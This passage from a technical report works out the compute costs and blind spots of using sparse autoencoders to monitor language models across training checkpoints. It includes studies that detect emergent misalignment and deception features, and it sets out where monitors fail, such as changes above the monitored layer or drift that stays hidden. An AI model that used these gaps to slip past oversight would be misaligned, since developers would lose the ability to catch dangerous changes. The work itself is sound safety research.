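Refitting from random weights also loses the method's main advantage, the shared numbering of features across checkpoints. That numbering holds only within one fit, so each refit would renumber the features and might change their histories. Starting from the previous crosscoder would keep the numbers and shorten the fit. If each refit needed only a twentieth of the tokens, as in SAE-Track, the total would fall to about 27 checkpoint-fits (own calculation), but nobody in the studies above tried this.

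There are several cheaper arrangements, each with some loss of information.

| Arrangement | Checkpoint-fits after 32 checkpoints (own calculation) | Numbering | Tested in these studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint fit after the run | 32 | One for the whole run | Yes |
| Refit on all past checkpoints | 528 | New at each refit | No |
| Rolling pairs | 62 | New for each pair | Single pairs, but not a linked series |
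| Newest checkpoint plus two anchors | 93 | New for each fit | Triplets, after training had finished |
| New encoder and decoder for a fixed code | About 26 | One, but with no new features | No |

Rolling pairs compare each checkpoint with the one before. *Crosscoding Through Time* fitted pairs like this, mainly to check its triplets. They suit a developer who only wants to know what changed since the previous checkpoint. To follow a feature for longer, the developer has to match it from one pair to the next through the checkpoint they share, which brings back the matching errors of separate dictionaries. Rolling pairs also make gradual change easy to miss. If a feature's decoder norm rises from 0.50 to 0.55 between two checkpoints, its relative decoder norm is 0.52, so it looks like an ordinary shared feature, even if it didn't exist ten checkpoints earlier.

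To detect slow changes, the developer can keep two or three old checkpoints as fixed anchors and fit one dictionary jointly to them and each new checkpoint. A feature that has grown steadily since an anchor then stands out. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses similar triplets of checkpoints, but selects them with the whole run already available.

A developer could also fit only the anchor checkpoints and estimate the encoders and decoders for the checkpoints between them. *Learning to Read Out* tested this on eight Pythia checkpoints that its dictionaries were not fitted to, by averaging the encoders and decoders of the neighbouring checkpoints. On Pythia-160M, the variance explained stayed within 0.011 of the level for fitted checkpoints. The test was fairly easy, because all eight checkpoints were at step 10,000 or later, after the fastest changes. The method also needs a fitted checkpoint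 on either side, so it doesn't work for the newest one.

The remaining arrangement keeps the existing code and gives each new checkpoint its own encoder and decoder. Suppose the developer has stored the feature strengths f for a fixed collection of text. The new decoder is then the one that best predicts the new activations from the old strengths:

$$\min_{W,\,b} \sum \lVert x_{\mathrm{new}} - W f - b \rVert_2^2$$

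The sum runs over the stored tokens. Fitting this decoder takes about 4dF FLOPs per token, and fitting an encoder that predicts f from the new activations takes another 4dF, so the total is slightly less than for an ordinary SAE. The old checkpoints don't have to be run on that text again, and every feature keeps its number. *Crosscoding Through Time* suggests something similar for larger models, processing each checkpoint separately and combining the results step by step. Ge and colleagues also mention redesigning the crosscoder to process checkpoints as they arrive, but neither paper tested its suggestion.

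A fixed code can follow old features, but the developer would have to add entries to cover later concepts, as in a warm-started chain. A full joint fit can learn new features, but its loss also favours old ones. If two concepts are equally common and strong, but one is present at all 32 checkpoints and the other only at the newest, an entry for the older concept reduces the total error about 32 times as much. The new concept is therefore more likely to be left out when entries are scarce. Weighting the newest checkpoint's error more heavily in the loss would offset this, but the dictionary would then describe the earlier checkpoints less accurately.

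## Training a dictionary once and reusing it without updates

A developer can also train an SAE at one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to all later ones. With this frozen dictionary, every feature keeps its number and direction, and each new checkpoint needs only a short run over a fixed set of texts. But the model keeps changing, so the dictionary gradually stops describing it, and the method's usefulness depends on how long that takes.

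### The cost of one more checkpoint

The fixed texts are called the probe set. For each probe token, the developer runs the checkpoint up to the monitored layer, which takes 2φN FLOPs, and encodes the activation, which takes 2dF. Decoding it again to measure the reconstruction error takes at most another 2dF. With P probe tokens, the marginal cost is

$$b = P\,(2\varphi N + 4dF)$$

For the dictionary with 131,072 features at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B and a probe set of one million tokens, the model's forward pass takes 9.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and the dictionary takes 1.9 × 10¹⁵. This makes b about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or one part in 40 million of the training run's compute. A narrower dictionary would save little compute, because the forward pass accounts for more than 80% of the total (own calculations).

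Fitting that dictionary on 8 billion tokens takes about 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, as much compute as 10,000 runs over the probe set. If A is the compute for this fit, the amortization formula gives an average of A/n + b FLOPs per checkpoint. With 100 checkpoints, the probe runs add 1% to the compute for the fit. R is then about 0.026%, compared with 0.15% for a warm-started chain and 2.5% for new dictionaries (own calculations).

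A million tokens is enough to follow common features, since a feature active on one token in 10,000 appears about 100 times. A feature active on one token in a million appears only about once, so the developer should add texts likely to activate the rare features of interest. With 100 active features per token, storing the index and strength of each one takes only about 0.8 gigabytes per checkpoint (own calculation).

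### How long a frozen dictionary has to last

Suppose a frozen dictionary serves n checkpoints and the developer then fits a new one from scratch. The alternative is to update it at every checkpoint, at a cost of u each time. The developer runs the probe set either way, so b drops out, and over a long run the two methods cost the same when

$$\frac{A}{n} = u, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n = \frac{A}{u}$$

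In SAE-Track, a full fit uses 20 times as many tokens as an update. At that ratio, a frozen dictionary has to remain usable for 20 checkpoints to match the warm-started chain in training tokens per checkpoint.

Updates may take much less training than that. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) adapted an SAE from the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version with 5 million tokens. The adapted SAE reconstructed activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and used fewer features per token. At that ratio of 160 to 1, a frozen dictionary would have to stay usable for longer than all 154 of Pythia's public checkpoints. However, the update used smaller batches, so it needed a tenth as many training steps, not a 160th (own calculation). Kissane and colleagues also didn't check whether the updated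 features were as interpretable as those of the new SAE.

A developer can update a dictionary every few checkpoints instead of freezing it permanently or updating it at every checkpoint. This takes less compute than updating it every time, but the developer has to decide how long to wait between updates.

Suppose that the loss from drift is zero at the checkpoint where the developer refreshes the dictionary and grows by g at each checkpoint after that. Over n checkpoints, the average loss is g(n − 1)/2. If A now stands for the cost of one refresh, the average total per checkpoint is

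$$\frac{A}{n} + b + \frac{g(n-1)}{2}$$

Waiting longer reduces the first term and increases the last. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to n, −A/n² + g/2, equals zero, which gives

$$n^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2A}{g}}$$

For example, if a refresh costs 100 units and g is 0.5, the best interval is 20 checkpoints. If a warm start reduces the refresh cost to 5 units, the best interval is between four and five checkpoints. The marginal cost b doesn't affect the best interval, because the developer incurs it at every checkpoint however often it refreshes the dictionary.

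To use the formula, the developer has to express A and g in the same unit, which means deciding how much compute they would use to avoid a missed change. Suppose a developer would use 10²¹ FLOPs, about 0.2% of the Gemma 2 9B run, to avoid missing one important change, and each further checkpoint of drift raises the expected number of missed changes by 0.001. Then g is 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and with full refits n* is about 15. If the developer would use 100 times as much compute to avoid a missed change, n* falls to 1.5, and freezing the dictionary is hardly worthwhile. These values are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on.

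The drift rate, g, also has to be measured, for example by fitting new dictionaries at several distances from the last refresh, counting the features that the frozen one lacks, and subtracting the baseline mismatch rate. None of the studies below measured g this way. A rough estimate is enough, because an error of a factor of four in g changes n* by only a factor of two, and waiting twice or half as long as n* raises the combined cost of refreshing and drift by only about 25% (own calculation).

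The assumption of linear growth is a bigger problem. Models change much faster early in training than later, so a single interval can't suit the whole run. n* is proportional to the square root of 1/g, so drift that is 100 times slower calls for an interval 10 times as long. The loss also can't grow forever, because it stops growing once the dictionary is useless.

### Reuse during pretraining

Pretraining is the hardest case for a frozen dictionary, because the model starts from random weights and its representations change a lot. *Learning to Read Out* fitted an SAE to the final checkpoint's unembedding weights, and that SAE failed on early checkpoints. The study also tracked the ten dominant directions of the unembedding matrix without a dictionary. In the three Pythia models, those directions moved most between steps 128 and 512 and then stabilized. Features in the middle layers seem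 to settle a little later, after the sharp turn that Ge and colleagues found around step 1,000.

A dictionary frozen in the first thousand steps would therefore be out of date almost at once. One frozen at step 10,000 might last far longer, but the tests so far provide little evidence of this, because they applied the final-checkpoint SAE to earlier checkpoints, while a monitor has to apply an old dictionary to a newer model. The direction may matter. When Kissane and colleagues swapped dictionaries between the two versions of Mistral-7B, the base dictionary did nearly as well on the chat model as the chat model's own. In the base model, the chat dictionary's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own dictionary. So the failure at early checkpoints may overstate how badly a dictionary works on later ones, but a dictionary applied to a newer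 model also has to represent concepts that didn't exist when the developer fitted it.

Weights can also change irregularly late in pretraining. In Pythia-1B, *Learning to Read Out* found an anomaly in the unembedding matrix around step 116,000. Interpolating between the matrices at steps 102,000 and 116,000 explained only 36% of the variance at step 113,000. A dictionary refresh schedule based on the average drift rate would not have accounted for this.

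### Reuse after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually changes a model much less, and researchers have tested reuse in this setting directly on activations. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the middle layers of base and chat models and applied each one to the other model. The chat version of Mistral-7B has a prediction loss of 1.70 with its real activations. Replacing them with reconstructions raised the loss to 1.78 with the chat model's own SAE and 1.80 with the base model's SAE. By that measure, the reused SAE was almost as good as the chat model's own, and they found the same for the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B.

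The base SAE did worse on other measures. It explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat SAE, and used 126 features per token instead of 101. Its squared error was 26% higher (own calculation). These differences matter more for monitoring than the prediction loss does, because a developer following features needs the right ones to be active.

The comparison also leaves out unusually large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total. Many occur at the marker that opens a text or at an early line break. The SAEs reconstructed these activations very poorly when applied to the other model, and the errors spread through the rest of the computation. An error averaged over all tokens could mostly reflect these few positions, so it makes sense to record them separately.

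Reuse failed outright on Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the weights of its base and chat versions. A follow-up, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk et al., 2024), tested reuse on two models fine-tuned for specific skills. An SAE from the base Mistral-7B still worked reasonably well after the model was fine-tuned on mathematics, but an SAE from the base Gemma-2b degraded badly on a version fine-tuned to write Python. The Python version had been fine-tuned twice, because it was built on the chat version.

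Before applying the SAEs, Kutsyk and colleagues compared each model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. A dictionary that could only reproduce the old activation, optimally scaled, would miss about 7% of the new activation's squared length for Mistral and 55% for Gemma (own calculation). Comparing activations needs only forward passes, so a developer could do it at every checkpoint, but two models are too few to set a similarity threshold.

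A dictionary can also fail because the data have changed. *Sparse Autoencoders for LoRA-Adapted CLIP Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested reuse on CLIP, a model of images and text. SAEs trained on the original model became unreliable after fine-tuning as the new images differed more from the everyday photographs typical of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Reconstruction error, sparsity and the use of individual features all got worse. A fixed probe set can miss this failure if its texts resemble the data on which the developer fitted the dictionary, because reconstruction can remain accurate on those texts while the dictionary fails on the new material that the model is learning. Part of the probe set should therefore come from the data the developer is about to add.

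Repairing a dictionary that has drifted may take little compute. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved SAE weights between models of different sizes with an affine map, which is a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset. A developer could fit the same kind of map from new activations to old ones on the probe set. For Gemma 2 9B, fitting it would take less than 1% of the compute of the forward pass on the probe set (own calculation). The map would preserve the features' numbering and correct shifts, stretches and rotations that all features share, but it couldn't add a missing feature. How well it works between checkpoints is an open question.

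### A frozen dictionary as a warning of misalignment

The studies above measure reconstruction. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer can use a frozen dictionary to detect that a model is becoming dangerous. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions too.

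They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven datasets, using LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights. Every 10 steps, they asked the model 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers were misaligned. The monitor did not use these answers. It ran 115 neutral prompts through the checkpoint and averaged the activations at the last token of each prompt.

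Their main method projects this average onto seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They found each direction by running the original model with system prompts that encourage or discourage the trait and taking the difference between the average activations. A regression model then predicts the rate of misaligned answers from how far the checkpoint has moved along the seven directions. For comparison, they also trained an SAE with 256 features on each original model, froze it, and used its feature strengths as inputs to the same kinds of regression model. Training each SAE took a few seconds on a single A6000 GPU.

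They calibrated the regression models on four datasets and tested them on 468 checkpoints from the other three, of which 217 were dangerous. The last column gives AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
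| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven main directions of change in the activations | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Size of the change in the average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Frozen SAE, 256 features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The frozen SAE did worse than the size of the change, a single number that can be computed without a dictionary. The table shows the SAE monitor at its best, using the version that missed the fewest dangerous test checkpoints. The frozen SAE also saved no compute during monitoring, since all the activation-based signals use the same forward pass.

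Still, this dictionary was unusually weak. The activations have 3,584 or 4,096 dimensions, so 256 features give an expansion factor of about 0.07, whereas the SAEs described so far have several times more features than dimensions. The study also averaged the activations before encoding them. A feature with a strength of 5 on only one of 115 prompts contributes just 0.04 to the average, and the encoder could easily miss it. Each regression model also had 256 inputs but only 156 calibration checkpoints to fit them, which raises the risk of overfitting. The result is a good reason not to rely on a tiny dictionary trained in seconds, but it is much weaker evidence about a conventional dictionary that encodes each token separately.

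The trait directions had an advantage because they were chosen for this task. Seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. A developer who knows what to look for can therefore do very well with a few directions and no dictionary.

Most of the cost was in the calibration. It required 48 fine-tuning runs with 624 checkpoints, and therefore about 45,000 graded answers (own calculation). In the amortization formula, this belongs in A, and it pays off only if the monitor works on later runs. Nghiem and colleagues tested how far it could be reused:

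- On the same models with all weights trained instead of LoRA, the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints.
- On Qwen 2.5 14B, a random forest calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. Calibrating it on that model's own runs reduced this to 16.4%.
- When fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm.

The alarm also gave little advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four.

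Short fine-tuning runs also call for smaller probe sets. Each run went through 1,000 examples twice, which is 600,000 tokens if an example averages 300. Running a million-token probe set through half the model at all 13 checkpoints would then take several times as much compute as the training (own calculation). A set of 115 prompts is a more sensible size here.

### New concepts along old directions

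A frozen dictionary can't be used to identify a concept for which it has no feature, but a new concept may still increase the reconstruction error, depending on its direction. Suppose the concept has a strength of 5, and its direction is at an angle θ to the nearest old feature, the only one that responds. With no offsets, the encoder gives the old feature a strength of 5 cos θ, leaving a squared error of 25 sin² θ.

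| Angle to the old feature | Strength of the old feature | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 25 |
| 60° | 2.5 | 18.75 |
| 30° | 4.33 | 6.25 |
| 0° | 5 | 0 |

At 90 degrees, the concept appears entirely as error. As the angle shrinks, the error falls and the old feature activates on inputs where it used to be inactive. At zero degrees, the error doesn't change, and the new concept appears only as activity in the old feature. The same happens if the concept lies between two old features that can reconstruct it together, like the French legal text in the earlier example. The only sign of the new concept is then that the two features activate together more often or more strongly.

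How common each case is depends on the directions that represent new concepts. Many new concepts are probably built out of related ones, so they would often lie closer to an existing feature than a random direction would. If a new concept's direction were random, the nearest of 131,072 randomly placed features in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions would typically be about 86 degrees away, and the concept would appear almost entirely as error (own calculation).

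Much of the change that predicts emergent misalignment seems to follow directions the model already had. Nghiem and colleagues took trait directions from models that hadn't yet been fine-tuned, and movement along those directions predicted the new behaviour very well. A monitor that tracks only reconstruction error could miss such a change, but a frozen dictionary that contains the relevant features could show it as a change in their activity.

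Reconstruction error can also raise false alarms, because harmless training moves the activations too. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned models on identical prompts about extreme sports, with either reckless or safety-conscious answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on the safe answers moved the model 72% as far in trait space as training on the reckless ones, but the safely trained model gave no misaligned answers.

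Ordinary drift can hide a rare concept, even one that is perpendicular to every old feature. In the earlier example, missing 100 rare concepts lowered the average explained variance by only 0.01 percentage points. The base SAE's shortfall on the chat version of Mistral-7B was about 8 percentage points, more than 800 times as large (own calculation). Each of the 100 concepts would appear on only about ten tokens in a million-token probe set, so the developer would have to look at the error token by token to find it.

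## Monitoring fewer layers with smaller dictionaries

The methods described so far save compute by fitting dictionaries less often or on fewer tokens. A developer can also shrink the monitor by placing dictionaries at only some layers or giving each one fewer features. Either change reduces the compute for fitting proportionally. But the model still has to process the text, so further cuts eventually save little and mainly reduce what the monitor can detect.

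### Where the savings run out

In the earlier estimate of the monitoring ratio,

$$R \approx \frac{KT}{D}\left(\frac{\varphi}{3} + \frac{5}{36}\,em\right)$$

the share of layers m and the expansion factor e appear only as a product. Monitoring a tenth of the layers therefore saves as much fitting as making every dictionary a tenth as wide. Neither changes the harvesting term, φ/3, unless the developer also drops the deepest layers and stops the forward pass earlier.

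Suppose a model has 60 layers, the dictionaries have an expansion factor of 16, and the harvested tokens equal 1% of the training tokens. All figures are this report's own calculations.

| Dictionaries | Harvesting term | Fitting term | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 layers | 0.33 | 2.22 | 2.6% |
| Every tenth layer, up to the last | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.56% |
| Layer 30 only | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20% |

Using a tenth of the dictionaries reduces R by a factor of 4.6, and using a sixtieth reduces it by a factor of 12.5. With a full forward pass, harvesting takes more compute than fitting when em is below 2.4, which in this model means fewer than nine dictionaries. For layer 30 alone, harvesting accounts for 82% of the total.

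The most useful next cut depends on which term dominates. Halving the width saves 43% of the compute with dictionaries at all 60 layers, but only 9% with one at layer 30. For the single dictionary, halving the number of tokens saves 50%, moving the dictionary to layer 15 saves 41%, and capturing activations during training saves 82%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), for example, reports that SAEs with 4,096 features trained much faster on 200 million synthetic samples than SAEs did on a language model's activations, because there was no forward pass to run.

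Adding a dictionary takes less compute if it sits below the deepest one already in use. Adding one at layer 15 to the monitor at layer 30 raises R by 18%, while adding one at layer 45 raises it by 59% because the forward pass has to run to a deeper layer (own calculation).

R also leaves out the work of naming features. *Group-SAE* (2024) reports that interpreting them can cost thousands of dollars even with automated methods. Using fewer or narrower dictionaries leaves fewer features to interpret, so it can be worthwhile even when it saves little compute.

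### What the skipped layers contain

Monitoring every tenth layer works well if the layers in between contain much the same features. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit examined this in *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) using Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers. They ran 26,074 exam questions through the model and saved the activation at the last token of each. They then fitted SAEs with 512 entries, only one of which could be active per question. A language model labeled the entries, and they kept those whose labels passed a strict check.

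The features depended heavily on the layer. Dictionaries from layers 0 and 2 responded strongly near the input and weakly in the middle of the model, then partly recovered at the end. Those from layers 10 and 15 responded mainly around their own layers, while the one from layer 30 responded across a broader range of upper layers. This suggests that a single dictionary from a middle layer would represent both ends of the model poorly.

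Applying one layer's dictionary to another layer tests whether a feature keeps its direction, not whether the concept is present. If the same concept has a different direction at layer 20, the dictionary from layer 2 will not detect it. Allowing only one active entry per question makes this worse, because a shift shared by all the activations could cause the same entry to be the active one every time. Every other feature would then appear to have vanished.

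The same problem affects their results over time. They applied the final checkpoint's SAE to 25 checkpoints and found that fewer than 3% of the labelled concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, compared with more than 99% at the end. Physics and law concepts appeared almost immediately, but history and biology concepts were absent until about step 10,000. The share of active concepts fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganizing its features, but the final dictionary may also have been a poor fit for the checkpoint at step 30,000.

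A developer might use a smaller model to choose the layers and dictionary width in advance, but this could go badly wrong if the smaller model lacks the relevant concepts. Sawmya and colleagues compared ten sizes of Pythia and found fewer than 5% of the concepts active in models below 200 million parameters and about 95% active in the 410-million-parameter model. For this comparison, they rotated each model's activations to match those of the 12-billion-parameter model. This alignment also improved sharply from 410 million parameters upward by one of their two measures, so the jump in active concepts may partly reflect better alignment.

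### Features that change layers

A feature can also move during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features through a small image classifier with 12 layers and 192 activation dimensions. They trained it for 300 epochs (passes over the data) on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and repeated the experiment on a smaller dataset. At each layer and epoch they examined, they fitted an SAE with 960 features to the activation of the CLS token, an extra position that summarizes the whole image.

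They use two tests to deal with the ambiguity in the Pythia results. One applies the original SAE unchanged at another layer and epoch, and the other looks for the most similar feature in the SAE fitted at that layer and epoch. Both compare how a feature ranks the same images, and they keep the higher score, so they can still recognize a feature that has changed direction. They classed a feature as migratory if the layer where it was most detectable shifted by more than one layer during its active life.

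Features migrated most often early in training, usually towards earlier layers. At most about 4% of the features from any starting point moved deeper. Where migration was strongest, the average shift was about 2.5 layers towards the input. Deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than shallow layers.

A monitor at one fixed layer cannot distinguish a feature that has moved to another layer from one that has disappeared, or a feature that has arrived from another layer from a new concept. If language models behave similarly, a concept might form in the upper layers and only later appear in a middle layer's dictionary, so the monitor would report it late and misdate its origin.

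There is some reason to expect language models to behave similarly, since both kinds of model pass information forward through a residual stream. Järve and colleagues connect their long-lived early features to an earlier finding about BERT. But they trained their model to classify images under supervision, repeating the same images hundreds of times, while language models are trained to predict text that is mostly used once or a few times. They also studied only the CLS token, whereas a monitor for a language model usually reads every token. They leave other random seeds, architectures and training objectives to future work.

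It is also unclear whether the shift grows with the model's depth. A shift of 2.5 layers in a 12-layer model is about a fifth of the depth. The same proportion of a 60-layer model is 12.5 layers, enough to carry a feature past one of six evenly spaced dictionaries. If the shift stayed at 2.5 layers, it would often fall between two dictionaries and make little difference (own calculation).

### Relying on one middle layer

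A middle layer is still the usual choice for a single dictionary, for good reason. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fitted SAEs to a layer halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. They expected abstract features there, and found ones related to deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Many features responded to the same idea in several languages, and some to images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

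They also chose the residual stream because it adds up the outputs of all earlier layers. A model may spread one feature over several layers, a problem they call cross-layer superposition. A dictionary on a middle layer can read the combined output up to that point, but not the parts of a feature that later layers add.

A more basic limitation is that the activations at layer 30 don't depend on the weights of layers 31 to 60. If a developer fine-tuned only those upper layers, the monitored activations on a fixed set of texts would stay the same, whatever the model had learned. Pretraining changes all the layers together, so the monitor is unlikely to miss everything, but a large change can still occur above the layer it covers. The late reorganization that *Features have life history* found in Pythia-160M was in layer 11, the last of its 12 layers.

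Six dictionaries spread over the model therefore seem much safer than one, and take less than three times the compute in the 60-layer example. The developer could also rotate them through the layers, covering six at each checkpoint and all 60 over ten checkpoints. This takes no more compute for the same number of tokens, but each dictionary would be updated only once every ten checkpoints, which weakens the argument for a short warm start.

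### Rare concepts need both tokens and features

A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens appears on average only about 1.5 times in an update on 15 million tokens. If its occurrences are independent, there is a 22% chance that the update contains none (own calculation). A wider dictionary doesn't help, because training a new entry requires examples of the concept.

Extra tokens don't help much either if common concepts already take up all the entries. Templeton and colleagues looked for entries corresponding to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. A dictionary had a 50% chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. They infer that a concept seen once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion live features.

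This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it extrapolates a long way. The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, because 65% of its entries were dead, and a billion is more than 80 times that. The test also used concepts that a single word can name and counted them by searching for that word, which can't be done for a tendency to deceive users under certain conditions.

If the rule also holds for smaller dictionaries, one with 131,072 live features has an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in 131,000 tokens. For the same chance of including a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens, a dictionary needs about ten million live features. On Gemma 2 9B, fitting a dictionary of that size on 8 billion tokens would take about 0.7% of the training run's compute, for a single layer at a single checkpoint. Templeton and colleagues point out that the amount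 of data might have to grow in proportion to the number of features. In that case, the fit would take about half as much compute as the training run (own calculations). Templeton and colleagues think finding every feature at every layer would take much more compute than training the model.

A missing entry doesn't always mean the information is lost. Their largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list them all. As in the earlier example of French legal text, a dictionary with no entry for New York City can still represent it by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York State.

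Small dictionaries merge concepts in a similar way. One San Francisco feature in the 1-million-feature dictionary corresponded to two in the next size up and eleven in the largest. The 512-entry dictionary of Sawmya and colleagues was far coarser. It had an entry labelled "Free Radicals and Psychoanalysis", and its entry for natural phenomena was among the three best matches for both biology and chemistry. A dictionary this coarse is adequate for studying when broad subjects appear, which was its purpose, but not for detecting one dangerous topic within chemistry.

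Standard benchmarks may not show what a narrower dictionary loses. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports tests of twelve SAEs on 113 classification tasks. Scores ranged only from 0.775 to 0.792, although the widest dictionaries had 16 times as many features as the narrowest. A developer who chose the width by this benchmark would have no reason to go above 32,768 features. A better test for a monitor is to plant rare concepts of known frequency in the text and count how many the dictionary recovers.

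### Choosing the text to suit the concern

The developer can make the concept more common in the text instead of widening the dictionary. As a made-up example, suppose a concept occurs once in ten million tokens of ordinary text but once in 10,000 tokens of a specialist collection. Ten million tokens of the collection then contain about 1,000 examples instead of one, and a much narrower dictionary might be able to represent the concept.

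One way to use such text is to keep a general dictionary and fit a small one to whatever the general one fails to reconstruct, so that the small one doesn't have to relearn verbs and punctuation. R would be about 0.02% for a run of 1 trillion tokens if the small dictionary were fitted at layer 30 of the 60-layer model, with an expansion factor of 2 and ten million domain tokens at each of 100 checkpoints. Harvesting accounts for about 90% of that (own calculation), so nearly all the saving comes from using fewer tokens rather than a smaller dictionary.

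This arrangement has a weakness during training. If the general dictionary stays frozen, its errors grow as the model changes, and the small dictionary may use up its few entries correcting them. If the developer updates the general dictionary, each update changes the errors that the small one must fit, which makes its features harder to follow.

Another option is to mix a little targeted text into the general data. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) fitted dictionaries with 131,072 features to 500 million tokens, of which about 35% were chat, 64% were pretraining text and 1% were examples of misaligned behaviour. That 1% is about 5 million tokens, but 1% of a 15-million-token update would be only 150,000 (own calculation). The paper used these dictionaries to help interpret directions it had found by another method, so it doesn't show that 1% is enough.

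How well enrichment works in general depends on whether a concept gets a feature because it is common in the SAE's data or because it is common in the model's own training data. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell, because their two datasets closely resembled each other. The SAE's loss depends only on the text it sees, which favours enrichment. But if a concept was too rare in the model's training data for the model to learn a distinct direction for it, the SAE can't find one, whatever text it is trained on.

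Enriching the probe set for a frozen dictionary is even simpler. Adding 10,000 tokens of relevant text to a million-token set increases the compute for each run by 1%, but it helps only if the dictionary already contains the feature.

All of these methods assume that the developer knows what to look for and can collect examples that resemble how it will appear, which is a strong assumption for behaviour nobody has seen yet. Stories about lying may activate a deception feature, but Templeton and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that the model is inclined to lie. In one of their tests, Claude was asked to forget a word and falsely claimed that it had. A feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer, and strengthening it made the model reveal the word. They say they might not have predicted this feature, so a dictionary built around examples of lying could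 easily have left it out.

A developer with good examples of a behaviour may not need a dictionary. In Nghiem and colleagues' work, seven trait directions predicted misalignment far better than a frozen SAE with 256 features. Templeton and colleagues derived directions from only a few examples, but they couldn't interpret them, and the directions mostly failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. Simple directions are probably the better choice for a known behaviour with plenty of examples. The main advantage of a general dictionary is that it can show something the developer didn't look for, and training it on narrower data gives up part of that advantage.

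### Making repeated updates cheaper

Efficiency methods reduce the compute or memory needed to fit dictionaries, so they help most when the monitor has many of them. If sparse kernels skipped every multiplication by zero, R in the 60-layer example would fall from 2.6% to 0.78% with dictionaries at every layer. With a single dictionary at layer 30, R would fall only from 0.20% to 0.17% (own calculation).

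The encoder then accounts for most of the remaining fitting compute. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shrinks the encoder by computing fewer scores and building features from pairs of them. For example, pairing each of four scores with each of eight others gives 32 features from 12 scores. With 32 active features per token, the paper's version explained 81.4% of the variance, compared with 80.9% for an ordinary top-k SAE. But adjusting one score alters every feature built from it, which could make individual features harder to follow across a series of updates.

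Expert-routed SAEs divide the dictionary into blocks and use only one for each activation. In *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), splitting a dictionary of fixed width into N blocks divides the compute per activation by N. But with 16 equally used blocks, an update on 15 million tokens gives each block fewer than a million. If the routing changes during an update, a concept may also move to another block and get a new number. *The Router Already Knows* (2026) avoids training a router by using the one inside a mixture-of-experts model. This router picks eight of 128 experts per token, and each expert has its own small dictionary. The router is fixed in a finished model but changes during a training run, so the same dictionary could receive different kinds of text at successive checkpoints.

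Sharing one dictionary among several layers is more promising for monitoring. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that groups layers with similar activations and fits one SAE per group. With six groups, covering 60 layers would take only as much compute as fitting six dictionaries, provided that each shared dictionary needs no more activations than an ordinary one. A feature that moved between layers within a group could also keep its number. However, layers with similar activations may not always be able to share a dictionary. In Pythia-12B, layers 4 to 35 formed one broadly similar block, yet the dictionaries from layers 10 and 15 worked mainly near their own layers.

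Lower numerical precision saves time and memory but leaves the FLOP count unchanged. chanind-goodfire trained an SAE with 262,144 features on Gemma 2 2B using 16-bit weights and an 8-bit optimizer state (the running averages that Adam keeps for each weight). Each step ran 1.41 times as fast as at full precision and needed 45% of the memory. In a matched comparison with 32,768 features, the 8-bit state made no measurable difference to benchmark scores, but the error was 23 times as large on the first token of each text, where activations are about 14 times their usual size. Such a fault could set off an alarm based on average reconstruction error even if the model hadn't changed. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average, reduced the first-token error to about twice that of full precision and added very little time.

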